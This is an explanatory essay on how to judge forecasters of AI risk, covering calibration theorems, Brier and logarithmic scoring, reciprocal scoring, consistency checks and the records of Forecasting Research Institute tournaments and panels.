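A forecaster's own opinion of her calibration is poor evidence of it. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day, after learning the previous day's weather, and whose credences obey the rules of probability. Someone else picks a set of days to check, deciding whether to include each day using only information available before that day's weather. Dawid proved that, for any set picked this way, the forecaster must be certain that if the set is infinite, the frequency of rain on those days will approach her average forecast for them. She therefore has to rule out being miscalibrated in the long run, however badly her forecasts have gone so far.

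Dawid thought this was a serious problem for Bayesian theory, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible one knows she might be. He recommended that she treat her own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and correct or replace them if their record is poor, though he admitted that this breaks the Bayesian rules. The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but found it less alarming. It concerns an infinite run of forecasts, so no finite series of bad ones can contradict it. It also assumes that the forecaster has decided in advance how she would respond to everything she might ever learn, which no human could do.

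Dawid's practical advice suits safety evaluators, whoever is right about the theory. An evaluator who says "when I say 5%, I mean 5%" gives her manager no reason to believe her unless she also has a record of forecasts and outcomes that other people can count.

Dawid's way of choosing days also allows a stricter test. A forecaster who always gives the average rate so far will usually look calibrated overall, but if rain comes in spells, she will fail a check of only the days that follow a wet one. Similarly, the person who gave every model 5% would fail if someone had picked out the ten riskiest models before the year began and checked those separately.

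A good calibration record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that chooses what happens. If Nature can predict the forecast, it can keep the forecaster poorly calibrated, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomizes can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

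A forecaster can become calibrated using only her record of past forecasts and outcomes, roughly as follows. Suppose that it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when she said 50%. She tosses a weighted coin to decide which of the two to say today. Rain improves her record at 50% if she said 50%, and worsens her record at 40% if she said 40%. A dry day does the reverse. With the right weights, the expected improvement makes up for the expected damage whether or not it rains, and over time her errors shrink relative to the length of her record.

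In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that people should test expertise with the Brier score, not with calibration. In their example, it rains every other day, so a forecaster who is always right and one who always says 50% are equally well calibrated, but the first has a better Brier score (0, compared with 0.25).

They also show that anyone can correct the calibration of an expert's forecasts as results come in, without losing the expert's ability to sort cases, so calibration is easier to fix than resolution. The overconfident forecaster with 200 AI questions had a Brier score of 0.173, with a calibration error of only 0.005 and a resolution of 0.077. Correcting her overconfidence would improve her score slightly, but adjusting the forecasts of someone who answered 42.5% every time could not produce her resolution.

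### Can a track record expose an overestimated tail risk?

A tail risk is a very unlikely but very large harm. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting records are almost useless for judging estimates of such risks. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. She may have that record because she predicts everyday events well, even though she overestimates rare ones by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think no scoring rule adequately penalizes this mistake.

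Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. The exact forecaster always reports it, and the cautious forecaster does too unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

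One reason these numbers are so large is that the cautious forecaster's mistakes barely worsen her score. If an event has a true probability of 0.1% and she says 1%, her expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, and her expected logarithmic penalty is worse by about 0.0067. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so her caution doesn't affect her score on the other ninety-nine.

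The other reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor have the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck on questions that both would have answered identically. Forecasting platforms try to avoid this. GJ Open ranks people within a set of questions by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty.

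The recalculation that follows is the author's own. The number of forecasts needed for a 95% chance of the right ranking is roughly

n = 2.7 × v / d²

where d is the exact forecaster's average advantage per question and v is the variance of the difference between the two scores. With different questions, this gives about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are, if anything, a little low.

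If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so luck on those questions cancels out. If e is the cautious forecaster's minimum of 0.01, the logarithmic score has d ≈ v ≈ e²/4, which gives n ≈ 2.7 × 4/e², or about 108,000. The Brier score has d = e³/3 and v ≈ e⁴/3, which gives n ≈ 2.7 × 3/e², or about 81,000.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula assumes that the total difference follows a bell curve, whereas the ranking depends on the four or five improbable events expected in a set of that size. Allowing for this, the exact forecaster would win about 93% of the time, and reaching 95% would take more questions.

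| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as AI as Normal Technology assumes | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, bell-curve formula | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, corrected | about 140,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,400 | about 1,000 |

The last row is the relevant one for testing skill at forecasting tail risks, since there is no reason to include questions on which the two forecasters agree. About a thousand questions is a lot, but far fewer than a trillion.

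Larger errors take fewer events to detect. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if 1% were right, and 99.97% if the right figure were one in a million. The result is therefore about twenty times as likely under the lower figure.

Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that all 300 events have a 2% chance of happening and that all of them have a one-in-a-million chance. Her credence in each event is 1%, but she expects a 50% chance that none happens, so a record with no events would not discredit her initial forecasts. She should still update as the record grows. After 100 events have failed to happen, her credence in the next one should have fallen from 1% to about 0.23%.

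Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will rationally report the high end, because scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare events so harshly. Under a proper scoring rule, however, her best report is the mean of the range, which is 1% in the same example. That may look like exaggeration because 1% is much closer to 2% than to one in a million in ratio terms, but it is her honest credence.

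### Where rare events still defeat scoring

The recalculation requires about a thousand independent events with true probabilities below 1% and clear outcomes, and AI safety has few such sets. If developers released 30 major models a year, with one forecast per release, collecting a thousand forecasts would take more than 30 years. Counting each month or each customer separately would be quicker, but those events are not independent, because a single way around a model's safeguards may work for every customer and on several models.

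Smaller risks need even larger sets of questions. Catching a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% would take more than 100,000 questions with true probabilities below that level.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also distort calibration measurements more when events are rare. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and the people judging outcomes get one in a hundred wrong. They would record the event about 1.1% of the time, nearly always by mistake, and a cautious forecaster who said 1% would look well calibrated. Incident reports about AI could easily contain that many errors, since someone has to decide whether a model caused the harm.

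Skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent forecaster of elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would persuade nobody, because it was earned on elections, which are unrelated to aliens. They think AI extinction is just as far from anything forecasters have predicted before. A good record on a thousand questions about cyber incidents would be good evidence that a forecaster can judge the next cyber incident, but much weaker evidence that she can judge the risk of extinction.

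Extinction can happen only once, and anyone able to check a forecast of it will find that it has not happened. A forecast of 0% would therefore get a perfect score in every world where someone was left to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that track records cannot settle the probability of extinction, but the main obstacle is the lack of events to score. The scoring rules work much better than the thought experiment suggests when such events exist.

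### Predicting other forecasters

Since nobody can score these forecasts against outcomes, some researchers score them against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two separate groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median answer. Organizers can then reward effort on questions about the distant future or about the effects of a policy that nobody adopts.

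The method relies on people expecting each other to try hard. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three get a prize if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same figure, their best choice is to do it too.

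Karger and colleagues tested the method on ordinary questions in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the actual outcomes, a second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 in the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 in the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 in the random-prize group. The difference between the first two was well within chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy did slightly better than rewarding a match with the panel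 (−0.61 against −0.51).

This shows that predicting experts' answers can motivate people as effectively as predicting outcomes, at least for questions with plenty of public data and an answer within four weeks. It leaves open whether the experts' median is a good target when data are scarce.

The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in the United States, and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low rank given to banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams ranked as the best single policy.

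The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, but the predicted effects of policies that the government did not adopt cannot. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by late September. Two groups may agree because they are both right, or because they read the same articles and made the same mistake.

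Karger and colleagues also consider whether reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to hide what they believe. In their model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, so her best report is a weighted average:

report = (a × own estimate + c × expected answer of the others) / (a + c)

where a is how much she cares about the truth and c is how much she cares about the prize. If she has no reason to think that the others see things differently, the two estimates are the same and she reports honestly. But suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and an earlier tournament has published a median of 3%, which she expects the others to repeat. With equal weights she would report 1.55%. In the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards said that they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said that they sometimes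 had not, with an average difference of 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the truth about existential risk from AI. They also expect the medians from earlier tournaments to anchor future estimates, which might then converge without new evidence. That seems a good reason not to treat agreement under reciprocal scoring as proof of accuracy. The method can still show whether people understand the views of those who disagree with them.

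Private knowledge is a further problem because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other side hasn't found. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team would not help an employee of an AI company who knew something confidential, because the same secrecy would keep all 50 outsiders from finding it.

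### Checking forecasts against each other

Another substitute is to ask one forecaster several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Someone who gives AI a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 and a 5% chance of causing one by 2100 has made a mistake that we can detect before either date.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to forecasts by AI models. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by making a Dutch book against the answers. For a statement with probability p whose negation gets probability q, that profit is

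−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted anything at or above that as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which makes it suitable for rare events. If the two answers add up to 96%, the profit is about 0.0016 when they are 50% and 46%, but ten times as much when they are 1% and 95%.

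They then asked whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they had generated from news articles, all with known answers. In the table, a correlation near 1 means less consistent models had worse Brier scores.

| Check | What consistency requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
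| Paraphrase | The same probability for the same event in different words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check gave the best indication of accuracy, plausibly because a model can't pass it by answering 50% to everything. Such a model passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Safety estimates often involve the same multiplication. If an evaluator gives a 40% chance that thieves will copy a model, and a 10% chance of a major attack if they do, she should put the chance of both at 4%.

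The correlations come from a small group of 2024 models, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than guessing. They also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations do not show that one causes the other. They built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to pass particular checks. It became more consistent on those checks, but neither its accuracy nor its consistency on other checks reliably improved. If developers trained a model to pass the checks, passing them would therefore be weaker evidence of its accuracy.

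Consistency checks are better at finding bad forecasts than at confirming good ones, since coherent credences can still be badly wrong. A failed check is still informative, and the result is available immediately. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so anyone can use them to compare forecasters before the answers are known.

### Scoring nearer events

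Unlike forecasts of extinction, forecasts about the next year can be scored, and there is good evidence of skill over such periods. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the first two years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions, according to *Research summary prediction polling*. Like Finley's percentage, though, this figure doesn't show whether events given a 1% chance happened 1% of the time.

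Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that even modest improvements in forecasts, reaching only one to five years ahead, would be worthwhile because so many lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones, because a record of predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting the next ones.

A milestone that is easy to judge may not be the one that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a combined probability of 96%. The question was to be resolved using graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy, because doing well in exams is so different from doing a job.

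Even a well-chosen near-term event is useful only if people agree on what it implies. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, and both give a 26% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control by 2030. One thinks such an escape is 80% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 20% likely otherwise, so she should raise her 10% to 31% if it happens and lower it to under 3% if it doesn't. The other thinks an escape is equally likely either way, so he should stay at 10% whatever happens.

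In 2030 they will get the same score, and the score won't show which of them was right about the connection. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for this too, by asking forecasters to predict which near-term questions other skilled forecasters will find most informative about the long run. That would at least identify the questions whose answers people expect to change minds, without waiting years for those answers.

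## How well forecasts about AI have turned out

Researchers can learn whether accurate near-term forecasters hold particular views about extinction only if the same people make both kinds of forecast. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other subjects for both kinds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants forecast AI test scores for 2024 and the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the institute has since scored some of the near-term forecasts for accuracy.

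### The persuasion tournament

The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages, which Clancy (2024) describes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. Finally, participants saw the forecasts and arguments of the other merged groups and could revise their own forecasts one last time. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

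One question asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. AI as Normal Technology gives the spread of answers:

| Group | A quarter answered at or below | Median | A quarter answered at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

People usually quote the gap between the medians, which is a factor of eight. The AI experts disagreed much more among themselves, since 12% is 48 times 0.25%. Citing 3% as "what AI experts think" leaves out most of that disagreement.

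Months of argument barely narrowed these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. Ideal Bayesians would have changed their minds more. Suppose a superforecaster says 0.4% and finds that a careful expert who has read the same material says 3%. Unless she has reason to think he is a worse judge of it, his answer is evidence that she has misread something, so she should move towards his estimate, and he should move towards hers for the same reason.

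*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

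Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better discussions might have changed more minds, but the disagreement was probably about more than AI. People who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A general view of how fragile civilization is could explain that pattern, but evidence about language models can't.

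In a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. According to AI as Normal Technology, the follow-up traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

In the original tournament, the most and least worried participants made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators, so scoring those forecasts will do little to show which group is right about 2100.

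In another follow-up, the institute looked for near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 candidate questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how they would revise their probability of extinction after each possible answer. By that measure, the average new question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Eight people is a small sample, and they may not revise their forecasts as they predicted.

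### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, had already proved wrong before the tournament began. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, used the platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system scored 50.3%.

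In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compares the next year's results with several sets of forecasts, including his own. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so he could check where the outcome fell within it. If a forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of outcomes fall below her 10th percentile, half fall below her median, and so on. The 2023 MATH score, 69.6%, was at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, and the MMLU score was at his 66th. Both are consistent with good calibration, but he notes that two results are too few to establish much.

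The Hypermind crowd forecast the MATH score well but gave almost no probability to an MMLU score as high as the actual one. The forecasters could have avoided part of this error without foreseeing any new discovery. In July 2022 their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, yet Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%. The website may also have contributed, since one participant remembered that an earlier version limited how wide a distribution people could enter.

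Steinhardt also wrote down his reasons in advance, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He listed several ways in which MATH scores might improve and thought a total gain of 14 percentage points was easy to imagine. The actual gain was about 18 points and came largely from sources on his list, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. For MMLU, he correctly expected most of the improvement to come from larger models. Checking a forecaster's reasons is useful when there are few outcomes to score, because someone who makes two accurate forecasts deserves more trust if they also gave good reasons for them.

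Small differences in the resolution criteria can affect a forecast's score as much as the forecaster's skill does. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to a result of 84.3% on MATH by a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The rules excluded calculators because the people who set the human comparison scores had worked without them. A forecast of 84% for systems with every available tool would therefore have scored badly despite being nearly right about the technology.

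### How the tournament's near-term forecasts did

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that the experts and the superforecasters had performed about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

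The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

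| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but progress was slower than either group predicted, so the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

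Over all 38 questions, the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within what chance could produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median forecast did not beat the trend formula. The questions were easy to predict with these formulas, since many concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly.

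Participants also seem to have expected slow growth in spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The superforecasters put current spending on the largest training run at $35 million, growing by 6.4% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch put it at $60 million, growing by 34% to 91.4%. After ten years, the superforecasters' highest growth rate gives about $99 million and Epoch's lowest gives about $1.1 billion. Epoch's figures are also estimates, so the comparison can't show who was right.

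### One surprise or four?

Four underestimates in a row look like proof of miscalibration. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

The outcomes were far from independent, though, because better language models raise scores on both mathematics and reading tests. If the outcomes were linked as closely as possible, the least likely one would never happen without the other three. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of that one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

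These two calculations are rough because they treat each group as a single forecaster, but they show how much depends on correlation. The experts' results could be a single piece of bad luck that a calibrated forecaster would have about one time in twelve. The superforecasters' results would require bad luck with a one-in-43 chance even under the most generous assumption, so it is more likely that they were overconfident that progress would be slow.

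One participant had also warned the others during the tournament not to underestimate future progress, citing Steinhardt's first results. In July 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters had been 95% sure that the score would still be below 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after learning about Minerva, but still gave the actual outcome only a 9.3% chance. A second large surprise in the same direction, after a warning, suggests that forecasters did not widen their estimates enough.

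Some people had inside information and were not surprised. A participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind forecasts wrote that he had declined to answer the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Outside forecasters may thus be well calibrated given what they can know, and still be repeatedly surprised by results that developers already have. An evaluator who uses public forecasts to decide when to prepare for a capability should allow for this.

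### Does accuracy go with a particular view of extinction?

The institute divided participants into quarters by near-term accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

This result is weaker than it may appear. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before one can distinguish it from zero. Luck in the accuracy scores also hides any real relationship. If r is the correlation between true skill and views on risk, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

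observed correlation = r × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that comes from differences in skill. If that share were a quarter, which is plausible with only 38 partly related questions, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The tournament therefore leaves room for a moderate link between skill and views on risk. But anyone who claims that the better forecasters are on her side about extinction has no support from these data.

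The tournament's other measure of skill, how well people predicted other participants' answers, did correlate with views on risk. Those who did best on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Superforecasters did better on this measure than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions without knowing more about the world.

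More questions resolve in 2030, and some will better show which group forecast more accurately. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favor the experts far more strongly than the opposite result would favor the superforecasters. The experts thought an affirmation nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters thought its absence only 1.09 times as likely as the experts did (99% against 91%).

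### A panel that answers every month

A tournament held every few years gives little warning of an error. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This group is broader than the tournament's AI experts, so a difference between their answers need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

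In Wave 2, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. The forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Researchers can score them at each of these dates rather than only in 2040. But someone will have to decide what counts as substantial help, and mathematicians may need a long time to check a claimed proof.

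Wave 4 asked about AI's effect on AI research. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's forecasters and the Hypermind crowd also underestimated progress.

As with the tournament's four AI outcomes, this is stronger evidence of miscalibration if it reflects many separate surprises rather than a few. The panel's monthly questions will produce many more resolved forecasts, but a hundred questions that all depend on the next generation of models may amount to only a few independent tests.

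The stronger evidence is that the errors have gone in the same direction in several periods. Forecasters underestimated AI performance on MATH in 2022 and 2024, on MMLU in 2023 and 2024, and on the Olympiad in 2025. Some of these results came from different advances, so there is good reason to move expert medians for AI benchmarks towards faster progress. How far to move them is uncertain. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had already adjusted by 2022, and neither underestimated both benchmarks in 2023.

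Researchers can also use the panel to look for errors before any outcome is known. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 10% chance but expects to give it 20% next year should say about 20% now. One large revision may be a sensible response to news, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that she is reacting too slowly.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large shift of this kind. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. However,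 the methods are less independent than they look, because the researchers, traders and modellers all watched the same AI systems being released.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers Wave 8 of the panel, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time. Panelists also forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The experts' median probability that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Someone who reads "experts expect AGI in 2050" would probably assume a higher chance.

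Other summaries of the panel have caused disputes. In Wave 5, in February 2026, panelists forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with an interest in the answer, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post had left out nuances in the full report. Its advice to read the full report is still sound, particularly when a headline reduces the forecasters' range of dates to a single date.

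Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks enough resolved forecasts to check calibration. Benchmarks make this harder because AI systems often reach the top of the scale on leading benchmarks within two years. A question about the score in 2030 then cannot distinguish forecasters who expected rapid progress from those who expected even faster progress.

### From capabilities to harms

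All four AI outcomes in the tournament's results concern capabilities, meaning what a system can do. Safety conclusions usually concern incidents, such as an AI agent getting out of a test environment, or harms, such as deaths and financial losses. Someone who forecasts capabilities well may know little about incidents or harms.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI systems will soon be able to plan a devastating cyberattack, a 10% chance that someone will then use one to attempt it, and a 2% chance that the attempt will get past every defence. Her estimate of the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1%. If tests show that the capability exists, the first probability becomes 100% and her estimate doubles to 0.2%. But if the chance of getting past every defence is actually 20%, the risk is ten times her estimate, and no benchmark result would reveal the error.

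The tournament's superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived. Among those who replied to a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts 2%. Asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave 1% and 6%. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI had arrived by 2070, dividing the first figures by the second implies a chance of AGI by then of about 23% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. The two groups therefore differed by a factor of about 1.5 on whether AGI would arrive by 2070, and by a factor of six on whether extinction would follow.

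Medians do not divide as neatly as one person's probabilities, only about twenty experts answered, and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter. If the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own answers would imply a 1% risk of extinction. That is still half of what the experts estimated while uncertain whether AGI would arrive at all. The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a good reason to raise their estimate, but it does not justify raising it to the experts' level.

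Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities are useful evidence about harms only to the extent that someone's view of the harm depends on the capability. Someone who thinks cyberattacks will remain rare because AI can't write good attack code should worry when it can, but she has no reason to change her mind if she thinks they will remain rare because few criminals want to cause a catastrophe.

Incidents are a better test of the middle of the chain. They are more common than catastrophes, and each one shows that somebody tried to misuse a system or that a safeguard failed. Forecasters could compete to predict, for example, how many times in a year developers will report that an agent broke out of its test environment. The number of reported incidents depends on who is looking and what companies disclose, so it may rise because reporting has improved. Predicting breakouts accurately also doesn't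 show that a forecaster can predict how often one will do serious damage.

For harms, the tournament has so far produced mostly records of nothing happening. Clancy gives the median probabilities of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| Event happens by the end of | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
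| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

If no such pandemic happens by 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.75% and the experts 98.78%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.01, so a reader who had trusted both groups equally should still trust them almost equally. Even a century without such a pandemic would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.07.

### Biological risk with a condition attached

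The Forecasting Research Institute returned to this subject in July 2025 with *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, listed on its Effective Altruism Forum page. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A forecaster can express such a risk as two probabilities, one if models gain a particular skill and one if they don't. This separates her view of AI progress from her view of biology.

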